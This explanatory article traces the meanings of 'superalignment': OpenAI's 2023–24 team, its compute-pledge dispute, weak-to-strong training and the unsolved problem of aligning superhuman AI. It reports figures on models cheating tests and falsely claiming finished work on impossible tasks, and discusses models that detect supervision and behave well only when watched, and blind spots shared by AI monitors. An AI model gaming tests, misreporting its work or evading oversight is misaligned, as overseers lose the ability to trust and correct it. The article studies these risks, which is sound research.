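# What "superalignment" means: four competing uses of the word

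## The word and the ideas behind it

Superalignment is a term from research on artificial intelligence (AI). It most often refers to the unsolved problem of getting AI systems that are far smarter than people to do what people intend. The word came into wide use in 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a research team of that name in the post *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, but people kept using the word and gave it other meanings. Some researchers use it for a training technique in which a strong AI model learns from the answers of a weaker one. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a version in which humans and AI systems both adjust their values.

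The older half of the word, alignment, means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend or value. *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), written for IBM, describes a well-known failure. OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to win the race, but the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could hit targets again and again, and it collected points there without winning the race.

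Researchers disagree about what an aligned system should track. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, proposed "intent alignment," in which the system tries to do what a given person wants. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), distinguishes this from sharing that person's values. A system that shares a farmer's taste for apples goes after apples, while an intent-aligned system has to judge whether the farmer would want apples or oranges, and would switch if she changed her mind. Another question is whose intent counts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, pointed out in its newsletter soon after OpenAI's announcement that people want different things, so AI safety will have to involve compromise between them.

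The other half of the word refers to a level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the disagreement. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires flexibility and reliability at or above the human level, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that human intelligence is general.

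Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical system well beyond AGI. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Journalists sometimes use a much stricter definition, as when Fortune (2024) described ASI as more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI chose superintelligence over AGI to aim at the harder target.

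"Superhuman" is a weaker word than "superintelligent". A program that beats every champion at Go is superhuman at Go and may be useless at everything else. Huang and colleagues already call language models superhuman on many tasks. The distinction matters for supervision because a human judge struggles to evaluate a system as soon as it outperforms her at the task she is judging, regardless of its other abilities.

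### Why human judgment stops being enough

The standard way to align a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on such judges. All the leading labs use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Its appeal is that nobody has to define the goal. No one can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two answers.

Developers collect many such choices. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict them: for a query *x* and a response *y* it returns a score *r(x, y)*, which is higher for the kind of response that people preferred. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, the language model $P_\theta$ should maximize

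$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(y|x)}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the model has drifted from $P_{\mathrm{sft}}$, an earlier version trained only to imitate good examples. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. So whatever the model learns in this stage about good and bad responses comes through *r*, which comes from human choices. Huang and colleagues point out that the method implicitly assumes those choices are correct.

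*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team's first research paper, describes a case where the assumption fails. A model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and a person has to rate it. If the code were only forty lines long, she could read all of it and notice, say, that one routine deletes files it should leave alone. With a million lines, she cannot tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers her questions about it honestly. She still has to give a rating, so she will base it on what she can see, which is that the program runs, passes a few tests and comes with an explanation that reads well.

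Suppose the model has written two such programs, one sound and one with a security hole, and the reviewer can't tell them apart. She gives both the same rating, so training doesn't favor the sound one. If the hole came from a shortcut that also makes the program faster, training favors the insecure one. Hiring more reviewers would not fix this, because averaging their ratings removes random errors but not the mistakes they all make.

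*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the harsher conclusion that training on approval pushes a model towards whatever its judges approve of, so the remaining errors cluster among those the judges are least likely to catch. The paper cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures do not prove that human ratings caused the behavior, but they show how much depends on the judge's knowledge. Evaluators who know that a task is impossible can recognize every claim of success as false, an advantage that the reviewer with a million lines to check does not have.

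It is less clear how early the trouble starts. Checking is often easier than making, and someone who could never have written a proof may still be able to follow it, so a judge can stay useful for some time after the system has become more capable than she is. OpenAI's argument was about systems much smarter than humans, which humans can no longer reliably supervise. OpenAI added in a note that other assumptions might also fail, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. That failure would be different from the reviewer's, since a model could then behave well only while she was watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that users' preferences are already a poor guide to how well they oversee agents, so developers who train on approval should audit it against independent measures.

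The main response to the reviewer's difficulty is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. A second model might list suspected bugs for her or split the program into parts small enough to read. Two models might also argue over whether the code is safe and let her decide. *What is superalignment?*, written by Jonker and McGrath for IBM, summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which people who answered questions with a language model's help were more accurate than either unaided people or the model alone. This is some evidence that such help works, but the model was nowhere near superintelligent.

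Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing schemes can handle correlated evidence. If the reviewer splits the program into a thousand parts and copies of one model approve each part, the copies share their training and so, probably, their blind spots. Their thousand approvals may then be little stronger evidence than one. Another approach leaves the supervisor as weak as before and relies on weak-to-strong generalization, the effect that Burns and colleagues studied, in which a strong model does better than the labels it learned from.

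### Two ways to read the word

"Superalignment" can be short for the alignment of a superintelligence. It can also mean alignment that is stronger or more thorough than usual. A chatbot of modest ability that never does anything its users would object to is superaligned in the second sense but not the first, because it is not a superintelligence.

The early sources support the first reading. OpenAI called the problem "superintelligence alignment" and named its team "Superalignment". The Center for AI Safety considered both readings within days or weeks and rejected the second, which it paraphrased as "doing alignment super well". *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) opens its "Super Alignment" section with the words "Superintelligence alignment". Burns and colleagues put "superalignment" in brackets after "aligning superhuman models", which lowers the threshold from superintelligent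 to superhuman but still uses "super" to describe the model.

Later writers kept the focus on superintelligence but changed what people are meant to do with it. Jonker and McGrath define superalignment as supervising, controlling and governing ASI. This is broader than aligning it, because a system can be controlled without sharing its controllers' aims. Huang and colleagues come nearer to the second reading. They contrast superalignment with "vanilla" alignment and describe a process in which AI models do most of the supervising and human experts check only a small share of cases. Half of what they describe is a new kind of alignment process, but the definition still requires a model stronger than human experts, so good behavior alone would not make a chatbot superaligned.

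### Four test sentences

Even with the first reading settled, the word can name quite different things. Each of these sentences makes sense in some current use of it:

- "Superalignment was disbanded in 2024."
- "Superalignment is unsolved."
- "We apply superalignment to a vision model."
- "Superalignment requires humans to change their values too."

The four uses differ on what kind of thing the word names, who aligns with whom, whether anyone can do it today, and what would count as success.

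The first sentence must be about an organization, because a company can disband a team but not a research problem. Quartz reported that OpenAI had confirmed the end of the team and that other research efforts in the company would absorb its work. When the word names the team, the question of who aligns with whom has no direct answer, because the team's mission concerns something other than the team itself. OpenAI's standard for success was to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. The team ended long before that deadline, but its end doesn't show whether anyone can solve the problem.

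The second sentence is about the problem of aligning a superintelligent system with human intent or, for some writers, human values. Nobody can do this today because no superintelligence exists. Burns and colleagues describe it as a future problem that researchers have to study through present-day stand-ins. As of May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still called the alignment of ASI unsolved. There is also no agreement on what a solution would look like. OpenAI wanted evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community, whereas the Center for AI Safety warned that alignment might never have a conclusive solution and might need ongoing vigilance instead.

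In the third sentence, the word refers to a method that can already be run on a computer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, trained strong image-recognition models on the labels of weaker ones. They tested several pairs of models on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and averaged each result over three trials. In one pair, the weak model classified 72.4% of the validation images correctly. The strong model, trained on the weak model's labels instead of the correct ones, reached 78.48%. In this method sense, success is measured by the strong model's accuracy, and the only human intention involved is that each picture gets the right label, such as "truck" for a picture of a truck.

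The word "too" in the fourth sentence separates this sense from the first three, which leave human values as they are. Zeng and colleagues want humans and AI to shape a common set of values together, so "superalignment" here names a relationship in which each side adjusts to the other. Researchers can work on parts of the proposal now, such as automated checks on a model's values, but mutual adjustment with a superintelligence can't begin until one exists. Success would be what they call a sustainable symbiotic society, a much looser standard than a test score. Their paper also quotes OpenAI's question about making systems smarter than humans follow human intentions and calls it the definition of superalignment, so readers encounter both the problem sense and the co-alignment sense within a few pages.

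| Sense and test phrase | What the word names | Who aligns with whom | Possible today? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team sense: "was disbanded" | An organization, OpenAI's team of 2023–24 | Nobody directly; the team's mission was to align superintelligence with human intent | No, the team has ended | Solving the core technical challenges within four years |
| Problem sense: "is unsolved" | A research problem | Superintelligent AI with human intent or values | No, only work on stand-ins | Disputed; for OpenAI, evidence that convinces the research community |
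| Method sense: "apply to a vision model" | A training technique | A strong model with a weaker model's labels, which it should surpass | Yes | Better performance than the weak supervisor's |
| Co-alignment sense: "humans too" | A relationship | Humans and AI with each other | Only in part | Shared values in a lasting human-AI society |

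## Superalignment as the name of OpenAI's team

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the word known in a post that OpenAI published on July 5, 2023. In it, they announced a team they would lead together. They used "superintelligence alignment" five times, always for the problem, and kept "Superalignment" for the team. The second word appears in the title, in the phrase "our new Superalignment team," and in the credits, which list Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the team as contributors. Sutskever and Leike didn't define it, and they never wrote of solving or applying superalignment.

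The title on its own is less clear, since "Introducing Superalignment" could refer to a field, a technique or a team. Readers soon used the word more freely than the post did. In its July 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote of "'solving' 'superalignment' in four years." By December OpenAI was also using the word more loosely. *Superalignment Fast Grants* described a new grants program as part of "our Superalignment project," which was larger than the team because it included paying outside researchers.

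It is uncertain whether OpenAI invented the word, and Sutskever and Leike didn't claim that it did. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) credits OpenAI with proposing the "Superalignment Problem," but posing a problem under that name is different from coining the word. The concern is much older, and the same passage cites Norbert Wiener's work of 1960 and a 2014 paper by Soares and Fallenstein for it. The passage's definition, about supervising, controlling and governing superintelligence, matches the one Jonker and McGrath wrote for IBM and doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. "Super" and "alignment" are both common words in the field, so someone may well have joined them before July 2023.

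### The plan

The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher," an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and "iteratively align superintelligence." According to the Center for AI Safety, this meant that the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on. People would have to directly check only the first system, whose work they would still have a fair chance of judging.

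Compute matters in this plan because the researcher is software, so a company with enough chips can run ten times as many copies instead of finding and training ten times as many people. The plan also depends heavily on the first system. If that system has bad aims, or makes mistakes that people miss, its successors may inherit the fault when people are less able to notice it. Most of the work that Sutskever and Leike announced was therefore about getting the first system right, by training it, validating it and stress-testing the whole procedure.

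For training, the team needed a way to reward good work on tasks that people find hard to judge. Its answer combined scalable oversight with work on generalization, meaning what a model does on tasks that nobody supervised. Suppose people can grade forty-line programs reliably but not million-line ones, and a model trains only on the short ones. It might learn to write secure code, or only code that looks secure to the graders. If the graders make no mistakes on short programs, both lessons lead to the same grades in training, and the difference shows up only in long programs, which people can't grade reliably. The team wanted to understand and control which lesson a model learns.

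For validation, the team planned to automate the search for problematic behavior, which it classed as robustness, and for "problematic internals," which it called automated interpretability. Behavioral tests find only the problems they provoke, so they will miss a problem in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Examining the model's internal workings could still reveal the problem.

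The stress test, the most unusual of the three, was to deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that the team's techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Medical laboratories similarly run samples they know to be infected, because a negative result means little if the test misses known positives. If researchers planted a hidden flaw in twenty models and their tools found it in only eight, a clean report on the real automated researcher would be little evidence that it was aligned. Finding all twenty would make the report stronger evidence, but not proof, because flaws planted on purpose may be easier to find than unintended ones.

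Leike had already been working towards this with the alignment team he led before. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* describes that team's approach as training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. The new team made the last of these its central aim and set itself a deadline.

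That deadline was July 2027, four years after the post. The text under the post's title says the aim is to solve the problem of steering and controlling much smarter systems within that time, while the body has the more modest aim of solving the "core technical challenges." Sutskever and Leike added that success was not guaranteed. They hoped that even if they were not very confident in their solutions, their findings would let OpenAI and the wider community plan accordingly.

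Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, publicly asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing. According to AIwire, Leike answered that the team would look at the data as it came in. It could measure progress on separate parts of the plan, such as scalable oversight, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. This is a reasonable way to run a research program, but it leaves much of Yudkowsky's question open, because all of those measurements would come from systems that people can still more or less supervise. The team could get good results on every one of them and still fail on a system that people can't supervise.

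Sutskever and Leike also distinguished the new team's work from what OpenAI was already doing on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. The new work came "in addition" to those efforts. AIwire mistakenly listed those topics as the new team's own. The mistake matters because a year later OpenAI's account of its compute pledge also combined the two kinds of work.

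### The team's ten months

Most of Leike's old alignment team moved into the new one, as he wrote at the time, and researchers from other parts of the company joined them. Sutskever and Leike also used the announcement to recruit, describing superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and inviting machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply.

OpenAI made the same appeal to people outside the company through its grants program. Aschenbrenner announced the program on December 14, 2023, the month the team published its paper on weak-to-strong generalization. His notice, *Superalignment Fast Grants* (For Our Posterity, 2023), gave a deadline of February 18. OpenAI offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000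 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

The topics OpenAI hoped to fund overlapped heavily with the July plan. They included weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, and interpretability, with an "AI lie detector" as one possible product. They also included model honesty and "chain-of-thought faithfulness," or whether the reasoning a model writes out is what actually leads to its answer. The program was for work on "superhuman" systems, a slightly easier target than the July plan's. The money could support research on the problem anywhere, regardless of what happened to the team.

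By then the team had, in practice, lost one of its leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that Sutskever never returned to work. Some other reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no role in directing it after Thanksgiving. If the sources are right, Leike led the team alone for more than half of its existence. They also believed that nobody else on the team had enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute.

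OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike posted only the words "I resigned" on May 15 and explained his reasons in a long thread that Friday, but Kahn dates the resignation itself to that Friday. In the thread, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

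OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone unit, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) described the team as "effectively dissolved." Kahn wrote that the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. These accounts are compatible, since the team ended but many of its members kept working at OpenAI.

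Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. Kahn took their statement to mean that they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. That would change the company's direction as well as its organization chart, because the team had existed to work on those future models.

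### Where the people and the word went

More people left over the summer, including Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. His figures can't show how many former members of the team stayed, because he counted everyone at OpenAI who worked on such questions, a different group from the 25 or so whom the company reassigned, and he wasn't there to see the later departures. He told Goldman that some had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

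OpenAI later disbanded a separate group with a similar name, the mission alignment team. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a company spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganization and said the group's remaining six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. The report mentions the superalignment team only as an earlier case. A statement that OpenAI "disbanded its alignment team" could refer to either event.

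Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, before the end of May and kept using the word. "I'm excited to join @AnthropicAI to continue the superalignment mission!" he wrote in a post quoted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, all of which come from the OpenAI team's program. Lazzaro thought the new job sounded almost identical to the old one.

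In that sentence Leike used the word, without a capital letter, for the goal that OpenAI's team had pursued. It can't be the team's name, because the team no longer existed and nobody could have continued it at a competitor. Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, had thus moved from the team sense to the problem sense in under eleven months. He called the new group only "my new team," so the sentence doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the name. He has since also described his aim without the word, as training AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly.

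### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI disbanded the team, it also had to account for a promise of compute that Sutskever and Leike had made twice in the same post, in different words. Under the title, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, they wrote that the company was dedicating the compute "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." They called the new team "our chief basic research bet" and said they expected "many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment."

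The first version can be read as promising the whole share to the team. "This effort" comes right after the team and its two leaders, and later in the post Sutskever and Leike ask researchers "to join this effort," which in practice meant applying for a job on the team. The second version more explicitly names the problem as the recipient, and the remark about many teams would be odd if one team were to receive everything. The post as a whole suggests that the share was for the problem rather than the team, but someone who read only the lines under the title had good reason to think otherwise.

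From the start, people described the 20% of compute both as the team's and as a share for alignment in general. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute" and, a few paragraphs later, that OpenAI had dedicated the share to alignment. The Decoder's *Superalignment* said it was for solving the core technical challenges. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then, which fits either reading.

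Even with the recipient settled, the amount is not. One of Kahn's sources told him that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth. Call the computing work that OpenAI's July 2023 holdings could do in one year *C*. At 20% every year the promise comes to

$$4 \times 0.20\,C = 0.8\,C,$$

and at 5% a year to

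$$4 \times 0.05\,C = 0.2\,C.$$

A back-loaded schedule of 1%, 1%, 1% and 17% also comes to 0.2*C*, but it gives a team almost nothing in its early years. A team that received 2% of *C* in its first year would have a tenth of what it was due under the first schedule, less than half of what it was due under the second, and twice what it was due under the third. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could cover chips that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received.

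The words "to date" make a larger difference than any of this, because they tie the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that its capacity doubled every year. Over four years it would have *C* + 2*C* + 4*C* + 8*C* = 15*C* to spend, and the smallest version of the promise, 0.2*C*, would be 1.3% of that. A promise of 20% of everything the company had in each year would come to 3*C*, so on these numbers, shortening the pledge to "20% of OpenAI's compute" overstated it by a factor of up to fifteen.

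### The dispute of 2024

Kahn's article of May 21, 2024 treated the pledge as a promise to the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023. The team received its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

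All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. Five sources thought the shortage had grown worse after the November fight over Altman, while one thought the team had suffered from it from the beginning. But they agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike had complained about this under his own name. The evidence for the shortage is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence about what the rest of the company spent on the same problem, which Kahn's sources did not address.

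Two months later, on July 22, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety." If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. They cited both the announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote, so they had the original wording, but their question left out superintelligence, the four years and the words "secured to date." These omissions made the promised amount larger and its purpose much less specific.

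Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he promised to keep allocating 20% of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. In the letter, Kwon limited the 20% to resources OpenAI had secured when it made the commitment, a restriction Bloomberg omitted. He also wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts throughout the company, not one team. Altman posted about the commitment on August 1, and NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reproduced the post. "As we said last July," he wrote, OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company."

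| Who described the pledge | What the 20% was for | 20% of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solving superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Compute secured to date | Next four years |
| Center for AI Safety, July 2023 | The team in one place, alignment in another | OpenAI's compute | Not given |
| Kahn, May 2024 | The team | Compute secured as of July 2023 | Four years, on no fixed schedule |
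| Five senators, July 2024 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz) | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | Not given |
| Kwon, July 2024 (his letter and Bloomberg's summary) | Safety work across the company | Computing resources already secured | Multiple years |
| Altman, August 2024 (NDTV) | Safety efforts across the entire company | "The computing resources" | Not given |

Kwon had a point that the announcement did not promise the compute to one team, and its line about many teams supports him. But his and Altman's accounts of the compute's purpose don't match the text. The July announcement said the compute would go to superintelligence alignment, which it distinguished from OpenAI's existing work on current models, misuse and bias. "Safety efforts across the entire company" covers both. Altman's "at least" was also new. However, the senators had already replaced superintelligence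 alignment with a broader term in their question, and OpenAI only had to accept their wording.

### What would count as breaking it

If the pledge was to the team and Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke it. While the team existed, OpenAI could answer any complaint by pointing to the fourth year, since the schedule put most of the compute late. It lost that defense when it disbanded the team, which could then no longer receive the remaining compute.

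If the pledge was to the problem, the company breaks it only if the compute used for superintelligence alignment across all teams falls short of the promised amount by July 2027, which is still ahead as of October 2026. The treatment of the team counts as evidence of a breach, because a company that meant to devote a lot of compute to a problem would be unlikely to keep refusing chips to its "chief" bet on solving it. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because other teams may have used compute for the same purpose, and former members of the team may have gone on using it after they moved. To settle the matter, someone would have to go through OpenAI's computing jobs and decide which count as work on superintelligence alignment. That is hard even with full access, because a method for supervising today's chatbot may also be a step towards supervising its successors.

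The company-wide version of the promise that Kwon and Altman gave is the easiest to satisfy, because so much can count as safety. In its grants notice, OpenAI wrote that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback "to ensure" that its AI systems "are safe." If that training counts, some of the computing power ordinarily used to prepare every chatbot for release goes towards the 20%. OpenAI could then keep its promise without any projects on systems smarter than people, even though the promise in the announcement was about those systems.

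Settling whether OpenAI promised the compute to the team or to the problem would still leave much unexplained. OpenAI gave no figure for *C* in the announcement, so an outsider could not have calculated 20% of it. It also set no schedule, and if a promise falls due only at the end of four years, researchers can't cite it when a manager turns down their request in the first few months. Neither reading explains why the team itself didn't know how to calculate the share. Leike had co-written the promise and led the team that was supposed to benefit most from it, or at least to be the main means of carrying it out, and he still ended up struggling for compute. The senators asked for a percentage in case OpenAI was not honoring the pledge, which might have produced a number. Kwon answered that OpenAI was honoring it, so the request for a percentage no longer applied.

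## Superalignment as a general problem

In the problem sense, superalignment is the question of how to get AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. OpenAI raised this question in July 2023 but used the word only for its team. In the notes to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode released later that month, the host of the podcast AXRP also used "Superalignment" as the team's name, in quotation marks, and described the team's task as solving "alignment for superintelligent AIs."

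By December, "superalignment" also referred to the task. On the first page of their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues use the word, with a small *s*, for the challenge of aligning superhuman models, and a footnote on the same page credits "the Superalignment Generalization team." Sutskever and Leike, who had reserved the word for their team five months earlier, were both co-authors.

In Appendix F of the paper, Burns and colleagues call superalignment "a problem we will face in the future," so the word clearly refers here to a problem, not to the existing team or the technique they had just tested. But they also thought people had to solve it before it became serious, because even one misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic. Engineers usually learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but this kind of failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

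Researchers therefore have to study the problem through stand-ins, and the appendix advises on how to choose them. An experiment is a good stand-in if its results don't depend on assumptions that will fail for superhuman models. For example, Burns and colleagues were wary of prompting a model with a few examples, since this encourages it to predict what a person would write, and they preferred training methods that push it to use whatever it knows. They also hoped for results that would help with current models, as a sign that the research was on track, but warned that alignment researchers often put present usefulness ahead of resemblance to the future problem.

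### Intent or values, control or governance

People who use the word for the problem still disagree about the target, the activity and the threshold. Leike told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the team had to distinguish a system that "truly wants to act in accordance with human intent" from one that only pretends to. TIME described the goal as making powerful systems "behave as their creators intend," which leaves out users who did not build them. Jonker and McGrath write of "human values and goals." Intent and values can conflict, because people sometimes intend things that most others condemn.

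Burns and colleagues chose the narrower target. One of the assumptions they list for their plan is "No need to solve human values", meaning that researchers could align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid the worst outcomes without first settling what people value or how to combine different people's values. They did not claim that these questions were unimportant, and they said that any of their assumptions might be wrong.

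The definitions differ on what superalignment involves. Burns and colleagues ask how weak supervisors can "control" much smarter models, while IBM's much broader definition also includes "governing" them. A law requiring a license to run a very large data center might count as superalignment under IBM's definition, but it would not answer Burns and colleagues' question. Leike wanted more than control. He told 80,000 Hours that the challenge was to know whether a system "is truly aligned."

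The threshold varies even within OpenAI's work. Burns and colleagues refer to "superhuman models," which may be superhuman in only some respects, while Leike spoke of a system "vastly smarter than humans." In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post written after he moved to Anthropic, Leike put the difficult point where models are so capable that "on many tasks we don't understand their actions anymore." This threshold depends on people's understanding as well as the models' capabilities, so better tools for understanding a model's work would delay it.

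A theorem prover might find proofs that no mathematician could find, while working only on the problems its user gives it and doing what she intends. Human values have little bearing on its work. The prover is a small success for superalignment if being superhuman at one task is enough, but it is irrelevant to superalignment if the word applies only to systems that surpass people in every domain.

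The prover is also a problem for Leike's threshold. Suppose it writes its proofs in a formal language, so that a simple program can check every step. The user can then rely on the result without understanding any of the proof, as long as the formal statement matches the theorem she had in mind. People can therefore supervise work they don't understand. Supervision fails when they can neither follow the work nor check the result.

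Suppose a superintelligence faithfully serves an owner who wants to seize power in his country. It is fully aligned with the owner's intent but badly misaligned with human values. Whether it is aligned with its creators' intent depends on whether the owner built it or stole it. It only partly meets IBM's definition, because the owner supervises and controls it but no public institution governs it. Burns and colleagues list misaligned and misused systems as separate dangers, so in their terms this would be an aligned system that someone misuses.

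Leike's position is harder to classify. He said in 2023 that aligned systems wouldn't let themselves be misused if they could help it. But a system that refuses its owner's orders must be following something other than the owner's intent, such as its developer's rules, the law or some wider set of values. Someone has to decide which of these takes priority when they conflict, and that is close to the question about values that OpenAI hoped to postpone in its plan. If superalignment meant only obedience to an owner, a company could truthfully announce that it had solved superalignment while its system was helping that owner overthrow a government.

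### Leike's argument for aligning only the next system

Asked how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had no answer and didn't think anyone else did. He added that people who are alive today might never be able to solve the problem. His case for optimism was that they don't need to. He had been developing the idea since 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, where he called it a "minimal viable product" for alignment. The argument runs as follows:

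1. People can align the next generation of AI, which Leike called GPT-N+1, even if they can't align a superintelligence.
2. If people can do this, so can an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are.
3. If people align that system, it can align its successor, which can align the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike expected systems that were good at machine learning research to arrive without his team's help, so he stressed that the team was not trying to build one. Its job was to make such a system trustworthy enough for people to use its research on alignment.

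The second premise is the safest, since it follows almost directly from what "as good as they are" means. But it only establishes that the system is as capable as people. If human researchers can't align even the next generation, a system at their level will fail too, and there will be no smarter, aligned successors to try again.

The third premise requires each system to be both aligned and capable enough to align the next one, so the gap in capability between successive systems can't be too large. Burns and colleagues assume that somewhat superhuman models will exist for long enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrives. Their example of a gap their method might have to bridge is four orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of 10,000. If the first automated researchers speed up AI development so much that the next system is far beyond them, they won't be able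 to align it. Leike acknowledged this risk in *Alignment is not solved*, writing that capabilities might improve much more rapidly as AI takes over more research, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

The chain also needs a lot of confidence at every step. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of successfully aligning the next. The chance that ten generations in a row succeed is

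$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

At 99% per step, the overall chance would be about 90%. The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that no system repairs an earlier one's mistakes. The odds would be better if later systems could find faults in their predecessors' work, and worse if each step were harder than the last.

The people who proposed the first premise have described the first automated researcher in different ways. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. Burns and colleagues, including Leike, expected the first model capable of such research to be "qualitatively superhuman along important dimensions," so that human feedback alone would probably not be enough to align it. Both descriptions can be true of one system because AI abilities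 are uneven. Leike's 2023 example was GPT-4, which spoke more languages than any human but was bad at arithmetic. A system that is human-level on average may already surpass its supervisors in the respects that matter most, in which case part of the hard problem is already present at the first step.

### Research that nobody can check

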